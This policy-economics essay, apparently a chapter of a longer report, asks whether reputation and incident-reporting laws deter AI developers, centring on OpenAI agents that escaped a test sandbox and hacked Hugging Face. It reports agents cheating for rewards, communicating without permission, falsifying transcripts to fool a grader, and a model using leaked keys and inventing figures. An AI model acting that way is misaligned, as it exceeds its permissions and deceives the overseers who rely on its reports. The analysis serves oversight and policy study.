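Customers' reactions are harder to judge. Montenegro and Ashley (2026), in *So This Is How AIs Attack*, warn against blaming the break-in for OpenAI's troubles with business customers. A regular survey of companies' technology budgets had shown planned spending on OpenAI weakening for most of three years. The July edition went out around July 1, about three weeks before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so none of the decline it recorded can be a reaction to the news. For the same reason, the survey can't show that customers stayed loyal afterwards. Montenegro and Ashley wrote three days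 after the admission, so their view that the incident would not change spending was a forecast.

The later revenue figures mostly support them. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. The third quarter included the break-in, OpenAI's admission and most of the damaging revelations that followed. At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. People inside OpenAI blamed the disappointing launch of a new model, GPT-6.2.

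These numbers could reflect a penalty for the break-in in two ways, but there is no evidence for either. Large customers often sign year-long contracts, so they may have decided to leave in August and only started leaving in October. Slower research after the break-in may also have made GPT-6.2 a weaker product. Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI also had few alternatives with clean records. Anthropic, its main rival, had disclosed break-ins by its own models.

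OpenAI's valuation is also hard to interpret. The company recently cut the amount it was trying to raise and the valuation it was asking for, and investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. But OpenAI was also losing far more money than Anthropic on lower revenue, and had reportedly committed to spend about $750 billion on computing power by the end of the decade. Those are reasons enough for investors to hesitate. An event study can't settle the question while OpenAI is private.

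A small loss of customers fits the studies of pollution, since the break-in harmed outsiders and didn't make ChatGPT any worse. The security company CrowdStrike did harm its customers in July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of their computers. Montenegro and Ashley say that its standing recovered within a year because it explained the failure fully and changed its procedures. If CrowdStrike could recover that fast, OpenAI had little reason to fear losing customers it hadn't harmed.

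### Punished for weak security

Most of the pressure on OpenAI concerned how it had run a test. California's complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI had put models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed testing environment without proper oversight. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) similarly concludes that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for the result. Security researchers interviewed for Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

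Some officials did connect the break-in with a larger danger. When Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced his state's investigation, he called the break-in an "AI lab leak" that showed people's worst fears were more than theoretical (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the investigation concerns consumer protection law and whether OpenAI can keep its products safe. The AI Kill Switch Act, the proposal that most directly addresses loss of control, would apply to every large developer, so it would burden OpenAI no more than a rival that had never had an escape.

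Weak security was a fault worth punishing, but it was only part of the problem. In its own account, OpenAI names four patterns in how the agents behaved: they cheated to earn rewards, kept going at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. A better-sealed test would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face without changing any of these patterns. If another developer had run the same models with stronger security, it would have faced no letters from attorneys general and no lawsuit, and outsiders would never have heard about the agents' behavior.

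OpenAI's changes since July fit this picture. CFO Dive quotes its promise to strengthen containment, monitoring, access controls and model evaluation during development. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, though he said this in support of a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Yet on September 3, six weeks after admitting responsibility, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that its reasoning was harder to monitor. Engineers had probably settled Astra's design long before the break-in, so redesigning it would have been slow and expensive. OpenAI could still have held it back, but the consequences it had faced for the break-in were not enough to make it do so.

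A hypothetical example shows the incentive behind these choices. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million a year to public incidents. For $40 million a year, it could retrain its models to remove the dangerous tendencies, which would halve both the number of incidents and the risk of a catastrophe. Retraining would save it $50 million, so it would go ahead if it had no other option. But suppose that for $20 million it could instead build stronger containment, which would prevent 90% of the incidents but remove only 10% of the catastrophic risk. Containment would save $90 million, so the developer would buy it first. Retraining would then save only $5 million of the remaining $10 million in expected losses, so the developer would no longer have a reason to pay $40 million for it.

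The penalty for small incidents would have led developers to contain the same models more securely. Outsiders would then hear of fewer escapes and have even less evidence of how dangerous the models had become.

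## Do firms become safer when their failures must be published?

A law could require developers to publish failures they would otherwise not disclose. But according to a famous result in economics, such a law should be unnecessary, because customers will assume the worst of any firm that stays silent.

### Why silence is not a confession

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer. The salesman can withhold facts but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can check each claim. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

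Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score, and customers pay more for safety. If no company published its score, customers would assume each one scored 50, the average. Every company above 50 would then gain by publishing. Customers would realise that the silent companies averaged only 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst company had no reason to publish, and customers would be right to assume that a company that stays silent has a bad score.

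The argument requires customers to know that a silent company has something to hide. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom mentions but doesn't explore the case in which the buyer can't. Duke University's lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025) explain that if some companies have no news, or if publishing is expensive, a silent company may be hiding nothing worse than a middling result, or may have no result at all.

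Suppose only half of the companies have measured their safety, and outsiders can't tell which half. Companies that scored above about 41 will publish their scores, while those that scored lower will stay silent, as will the companies that never measured. Customers will then value every silent company at about 41, the average for the silent group, even if it scored 5.

Measuring is still worthwhile in this example, because a company can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. Now suppose a law forces companies to publish any score they obtain. Customers can then infer that a company with no published score hasn't measured, so they value it at 50. A company that measures can also expect 50 on average, so it gains nothing from measuring, and even a small cost is enough to deter it. Such a law can therefore lead companies to measure less, unless it also requires them to measure.

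An AI developer has even less to gain from searching its logs for incidents, because if it finds nothing, it will struggle to prove that it searched properly.

Even the best firms sometimes choose not to disclose their ratings, so customers who always treat silence as a sign of guilt will misjudge some of them. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings.

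### Toxic releases

In 1986, two years after the Bhopal gas leak, Congress ordered American manufacturing plants to report how much of each listed toxic substance they released. Most of these releases were legal, and until then nobody had kept a national record of them. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) studied the first publication of the US Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported higher releases, and the reporting companies lost an average of about $4.1 million in share value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by about 43% over the programme's first eleven years.

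It is hard to know how much publication contributed to that fall. The companies with the largest share-price losses may also have been those that could still cut emissions most cheaply, or that expected the most trouble from regulators. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that the existing research was mainly event studies, which cannot show that plants became cleaner. Plants also supply their own figures, which are often estimates, so a company can lower its reported total by changing how it estimates.

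The share-price reaction seems real. Massier and Römer (2012), in *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, found that German companies' shares also fell when a European emissions register was published, although Germany already had advanced environmental regulation. But the earlier studies of pollution suggest that investors may have been estimating future clean-up costs rather than expecting customers to leave.

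### The letter in the restaurant window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant a card with a hygiene grade to display in its window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. The cards raised scores by about 5%. Revenue had previously been unrelated to hygiene, but restaurants with an A now earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. The fall in admissions mattered most, because scores could also have risen if inspectors became more generous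 once a bad grade could hurt a business.

The study became the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had also believed the result, and discovered the problem while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades, they found almost the same "effect". The effect of grading disappeared once they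 used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the statistical model.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too. Ho and colleagues had tested for this kind of spillover and found no significant evidence of it. But they acknowledge that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the grades prevented illness.

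Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about scores and revenue, and other evidence suggests that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning. But grades may improve without kitchens becoming cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and that grades in San Diego became inflated.

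### Mine safety in financial reports

Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required publicly traded mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. They must also tell investors promptly when an inspector issues an "imminent danger" order. A government website already published the same records, so the law mainly changed where people would see them.

A 2017 study by Christensen and three co-authors compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the new reports cut safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, adds that the sample included 151 listed owners and that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain the drop in citations.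 The safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in productivity at the affected mines.

Investors also seemed to react more strongly when a company reported an imminent danger order to them directly than when the order appeared only on the government website. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much, and the typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse.

Olsen and colleagues (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, found no such reaction to coal companies' regular safety reports. A single death at a mine usually did not move the share price. The two studies can both be right, because an urgent notice about one dangerous mine is much more striking than a table in a quarterly report. But if investors ignore the tables, their reaction is a less convincing explanation for the fall in injuries. Managers may have disliked signing a public list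 of their own violations, or feared an investor reaction that did not happen.

### One press release, many employers

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, started issuing press releases about employers it had fined at least $40,000. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) reports that OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

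Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the $40,000 threshold as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson compared later compliance and injuries at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. A press release improved their compliance by 73%, according to Talking Biz News, and they had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect.

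This is better evidence of deterrence than any share-price study, because the workplaces that improved were not the ones in the news. They seem to have wanted to avoid being publicized next. Johnson found evidence that employers mainly feared their own workers, who could make trouble over dangerous conditions. But a press release also publicizes the size of OSHA's fines, so part of the effect may be fear of the law. Publicity may also be becoming less effective, as the American Economic Association notes, because unions and local newspapers have both weakened.

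An early example from AI happened to have a similar design. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of three companies' face-analysis products, which were far less accurate at identifying the gender of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test the following year. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. Being named probably helped, but the comparison includes only five companies, and the three in the first audit knew what kind of test to prepare for.

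### What is missing for rare disasters

In each case, the published record named a company or workplace, covered something that happened often enough to measure, and reached people who could respond.

| Published record | What it measured | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Each plant's yearly releases | Investors, journalists and neighbours |
| Restaurant grades | Results of about two inspections a year | Diners at the door |
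| Mine-safety reports | Citations, injuries and danger orders | Investors |
| OSHA press releases | Serious violations | Workers and local media |
| Face-analysis audit | Errors on a fixed set of photographs | Business customers |

If the aim is to publish a developer's conduct before any disaster, measuring the risk is much harder than naming the developer. Even for mines, a 13% fall in injuries stands out clearly from chance only if there were more than 400 injuries to begin with, and for catastrophes outsiders have nothing to count.

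People who read about an AI developer's failures can also do less to protect themselves. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant is safer that evening, and a miner or factory worker can demand repairs to their workplace, but a customer who leaves a reckless AI developer gains very little protection. People can still respond as voters or employees, and Sanders found that additional data from the Toxics Release Inventory led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. For catastrophic risk, though, the most useful reader may be a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous test.

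A rule could instead require developers to publish reports of more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments, ignored alerts and attempts by models to deceive their monitors. Allmendinger and colleagues have shown that investors' reports contain little of this kind of information. However, often only the developer knows that such an event took place, so the record depends on its willingness to look for these events and label them correctly.

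### The conflict between blame and learning

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Some systems are meant to hold companies responsible, and others to help people learn from mistakes. Few do both, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their errors.

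Much of what an industry could learn comes from events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. According to another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

American aviation collects safety reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others describe what went wrong, and staff remove their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish an airline or a pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration does have that power, but it generally cannot use the reports against the people who send them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Since the system began in the mid-1970s, it has received more than two million reports, some containing safety information that was not available anywhere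 else.

Publicity would have discouraged many of those reports, and it also distorts the figures. Suppose an airline has 100 near misses a year and its staff report 10 of them. It then becomes safer and more open, with 50 near misses, of which staff report 40. Anyone who judged it by the published count would think it had become four times as dangerous. The easiest way for its managers to lower the count would be to make reporting unpleasant.

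Companies have found other ways to keep events out of the record. According to Wei and Heim, American carmakers under investigation denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem regulators had identified. Manufacturers have also used confidential settlements to keep dangerous products out of public view, and companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. An AI developer could do the same by storing its models' transcripts for a week instead of a year, or by calling an escape a "configuration error".

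According to a study cited by Wei and Heim, laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. So compulsory reporting can protect people, provided the law defines reportable events by what happened rather than by how the company describes it.

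### Would confidential reports work for AI?

Copying aviation's system is not enough. American railways have a version of it, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener. The developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. An AI model may cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a stranger's computer network, so no single group of professionals sees most incidents. A close relationship between developers and officials could also lead officials to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee.

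Even so, confidentiality weakens the incentive to hide an incident. Suppose publicity about a near miss would cost a developer $20 million, and one in ten hidden near misses eventually comes out. Hiding it is cheaper than reporting it publicly unless getting caught would cost more than $200 million. If a confidential report costs only $1 million in staff time, a penalty of more than $10 million for concealment makes reporting cheaper. A separate rule would have to require developers to keep and search their logs, because they would otherwise never find some incidents.

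Confidential reports of near misses can coexist with public findings on serious accidents, as they do in aviation. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what it thinks caused the crash, naming the companies involved. Like NASA, the board does not regulate airlines. It invites companies and outside experts to take part, which Wei and Heim think encourages cooperation because participants get information about the accident. American law also keeps the board's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages. This arrangement lets the public learn which airline to distrust while investigators still learn from the people who made the mistake.

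A similar arrangement for AI would send reports of a contained escape to a confidential body and reports of a break-in at another company to public investigators. Confidentiality should protect only the report, so that a regulator who learned of the same event from a victim could still act on the conduct. Otherwise, a developer could report embarrassing incidents just to prevent regulators from acting on them.

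Someone would also have to decide which incidents were serious enough to publish, and damage is a poor guide. A rule based on damage would probably have kept the posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki confidential. If OpenAI had reported them on June 21, when its staff appear to have visited the site, a body that received confidential reports could have warned other developers and online platforms more than two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. That might have done more good than a scandal in September, but it would not have hurt OpenAI's reputation.

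## What must AI developers report, and who can read it?

American lawmakers have adopted only the confidential half of that arrangement. Developers report serious AI incidents to a state office, which omits the companies' names from what it publishes. The laws also define a reportable incident so narrowly that California officials decided the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify.

### What counts as an incident

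The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of "frontier models". These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a capable model trained with less falls outside the law. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result;
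- a catastrophic risk comes true, which here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to provoke that behaviour.

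The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. San Francisco Public Press reported that California's lawmakers had weakened an earlier provision on hacking so that it covered only cases of physical harm, while New York's bill still covered incidents that had only the potential to cause serious harm.

New York later dropped the broader version. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's four categories. Its deadline is much shorter than California's and runs from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened.

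Illinois followed in July with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same template. Developers there will have 72 hours to notify both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

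The European Union's AI Act requires reports in more circumstances and covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

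The Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the reporting duty will have little effect before those dates.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the report make the firm's name public? | Maximum penalty |
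|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four incidents above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases | No. Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No. Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
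| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (postponed) | The same | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No | Set by each member state |

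Congress has not passed a law that replaces or adds to the state laws, although several proposals would. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. One of the House bills that Saxena found waiting for a floor vote in September would require incident reports and outside audits.

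California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of every report.

None of the state reporting duties specifies how thoroughly a developer must look for incidents. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic's models broke into an outside system in January 2026 and the company found out in August, so even if that intrusion had been reportable, a report in late August would have been on time. A developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies incidents, but the developer writes that framework itself.

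### Why the reports don't reach customers

Customers can't leave a company over a report that only a state office has read. The report establishes for the regulator what happened and whose model did it, but it doesn't make the harm any more visible to customers or help them attribute it to a company.

The anonymised yearly reports could even spread the blame to developers that weren't involved. Suppose California's first report mentions a single loss of control, and customers know of five large developers. If customers have no other information, they will suspect all five equally, and the developer responsible will bear about a fifth of the lost trust.

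California's lawmakers wrote in the bill that they exempted the reports from the state's public records law because the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would have described a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's systems, and publishing it before the flaw was fixed would have helped attackers. The law also tells officials to consider trade secrets and national security before they pass a report on. Aviation's experience suggests that people also admit more when they don't expect publicity. These are good reasons to withhold technical details, perhaps for months, but weaker reasons to withhold the company's name permanently.

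Without publicity, the main legal threat to a developer that hides an incident is the fine. California's maximum of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue for OpenAI, and only a tenth of the penalty that made confidential reporting cheaper than concealment in the previous section's example. The EU's fines are much larger, and a developer with $10 billion in turnover could owe $300 million. In America, the fear of being publicly exposed for hiding an incident probably deters developers more than the fine does, and that fear depends more on journalists and former employees than on the reporting system.

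The state laws do make some information public under the company's name. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, whenever they release a frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must say what kind of information they removed and why. They may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

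Public disclosures give critics something to check. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI replied that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Customers could therefore see the accusation against OpenAI but had no official finding to help them judge it.

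California requires no public report on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and only officials with a specific need may read it. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was used only internally.

### Did the break-in at Hugging Face count?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the break-in with the states' shared definition soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility. They ruled out the first three categories because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, has three parts.

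The law's first condition was that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, since outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The case became stronger in August, when the outside researchers reported that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. But the agents did this to fool an automated marking system, and OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover that kind of monitoring.

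The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception of this kind, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena likewise think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

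The hardest question is whether the break-in showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both. But they did so on a small scale, and Arnold and Llerena consider the incident far from mass injury or billion-dollar damage. People who know all the facts could still disagree about the answer. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must judge how much an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before it has to report anything, although reports are meant to let officials make that judgement.

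Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. A court could read the law differently, but a developer deciding whether to report will presumably follow the agency.

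New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force and would have raised the same questions. The EU's rules fit the case better, because serious harm to property can be enough and the code of practice mentions cyberattacks. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, which might cover the unreleased model. The exemption would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy.

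Public information doesn't show whether OpenAI filed a report with California or the EU. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but didn't specify which ones. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing in California, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

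No AI incident law appears to have made any part of the break-in public. Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and researchers OpenAI had invited added much of the detail. SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's and Meta's intrusions or the German wiki either, according to Mission Local. But California requires companies to disclose when hackers have stolen people's data, so state law can force the victim of an AI break-in to come forward while the developer responsible stays anonymous.

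California's November lawsuit did more to inform the public, because anyone can read the complaint. A court case takes much longer than an incident report, but it does name the defendant.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, so an auditor might at least have examined how OpenAI contained its tests. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

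### What OpenAI chooses to publish

OpenAI's own disclosure rules, announced on September 16, 2026, come closer to what is needed for reputation to deter harm, because the reports are public and concern a named company. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. If OpenAI meets the six-business-day target, the public will learn of an incident before California's deadline for developers to report it confidentially to the state.

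OpenAI published six reports along with the rules. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own working summaries, including some to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looking for earnings figures searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, used one, and invented the figures when it still couldn't find them. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models concealed mistakes and made up missing data. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) notes that all six cases came from unreleased research models or from training. The earliest dated from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard about it.

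These reports are useful even if they do little harm to OpenAI's reputation, since most readers may find a model's strange notes to itself less alarming than a break-in. Several describe a model hiding what it had done, which is the kind of behaviour that California's fourth category is meant to catch. OpenAI published them without first having to establish that they showed a higher catastrophic risk, and it says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

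But OpenAI decides what qualifies. An employee whose case is turned down can appeal to senior leadership, but the rules provide no outside appeal. OpenAI can also delay details for security or legal reasons, and the slowest track is generally for complicated cases involving third parties. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts would probably have been on that track. The incidents most likely to damage OpenAI's reputation therefore have the loosest deadline. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

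SB 53 offers a way to make such promises binding, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own published safety framework. If OpenAI wrote its six-day and twelve-day targets into its framework, California's attorney general could sue when it missed them. The fine would still be small, and the company could remove the targets later, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

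### Other developers and the Paris Call

In late July, KQED found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta did so soon afterwards. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers had disclosed none but might still have had failures.

Anthropic has published the results of its log searches, while OpenAI has promised regular reports with deadlines. Customers would struggle to compare the two companies, because each decides for itself what to look for and what to call an incident.

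Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement does not set a common standard. It has no deadlines, according to The Next Web's report on the signing, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Shared alerts could help one developer avoid another's mistake, but they would affect a developer's reputation only if a recipient made them public.

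### Names, auditors and whistleblowers

New York could make more information public without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the office that receives the reports consider new publication requirements, including for information about past incidents. The office could, for example, require a developer to publish a short account under its own name after fixing the flaw. The office opened its online portal on November 10, 2026 so that large developers could register before the law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

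Names would achieve little if very few incidents had to be reported. Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. It would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields like biology and hacking, and security failures, even if no one was hurt. They also want more detailed reports than the current ones, which require little beyond the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Developers would have to tell officials how difficult the test environment was to escape from, what instructions the agents had, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Officials could investigate if the developer's answers were inadequate.

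A broader duty would produce many more reports, most of them about minor events, and a small state office might miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena propose collecting most incidents in periodic reports and keeping urgent deadlines for the worst. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports so that nobody is punished for finding problems. That would encourage developers to search their logs, but it would also remove the reputational penalty.

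Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use. More officials could then spot a pattern across companies, but customers would learn nothing new.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies the lack of robust monitoring and reporting as the most notable weakness, and says that existing frameworks even use different definitions. It calls for research on how to harmonise reporting duties across jurisdictions. Without common definitions, a public register that names developers could make those who record incidents most carefully look the most dangerous. Another open question in the paper is how datasets can combine standard categories, which allow comparison, with free descriptions, which preserve the context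 needed to judge an incident fairly.

Outside audits could reveal how a company behaves before anything goes wrong. Illinois will require an independent audit every year, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements for publishing the results. In New York, a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would go further by having the state license the auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Auditors who could lose their licence would have a reason to be strict even with a company that was paying them. But licensing would not determine what they should measure. It is much easier to check whether a developer followed its procedures than whether those procedures were good enough, and a clean audit of weak procedures could earn a company trust it doesn't deserve.

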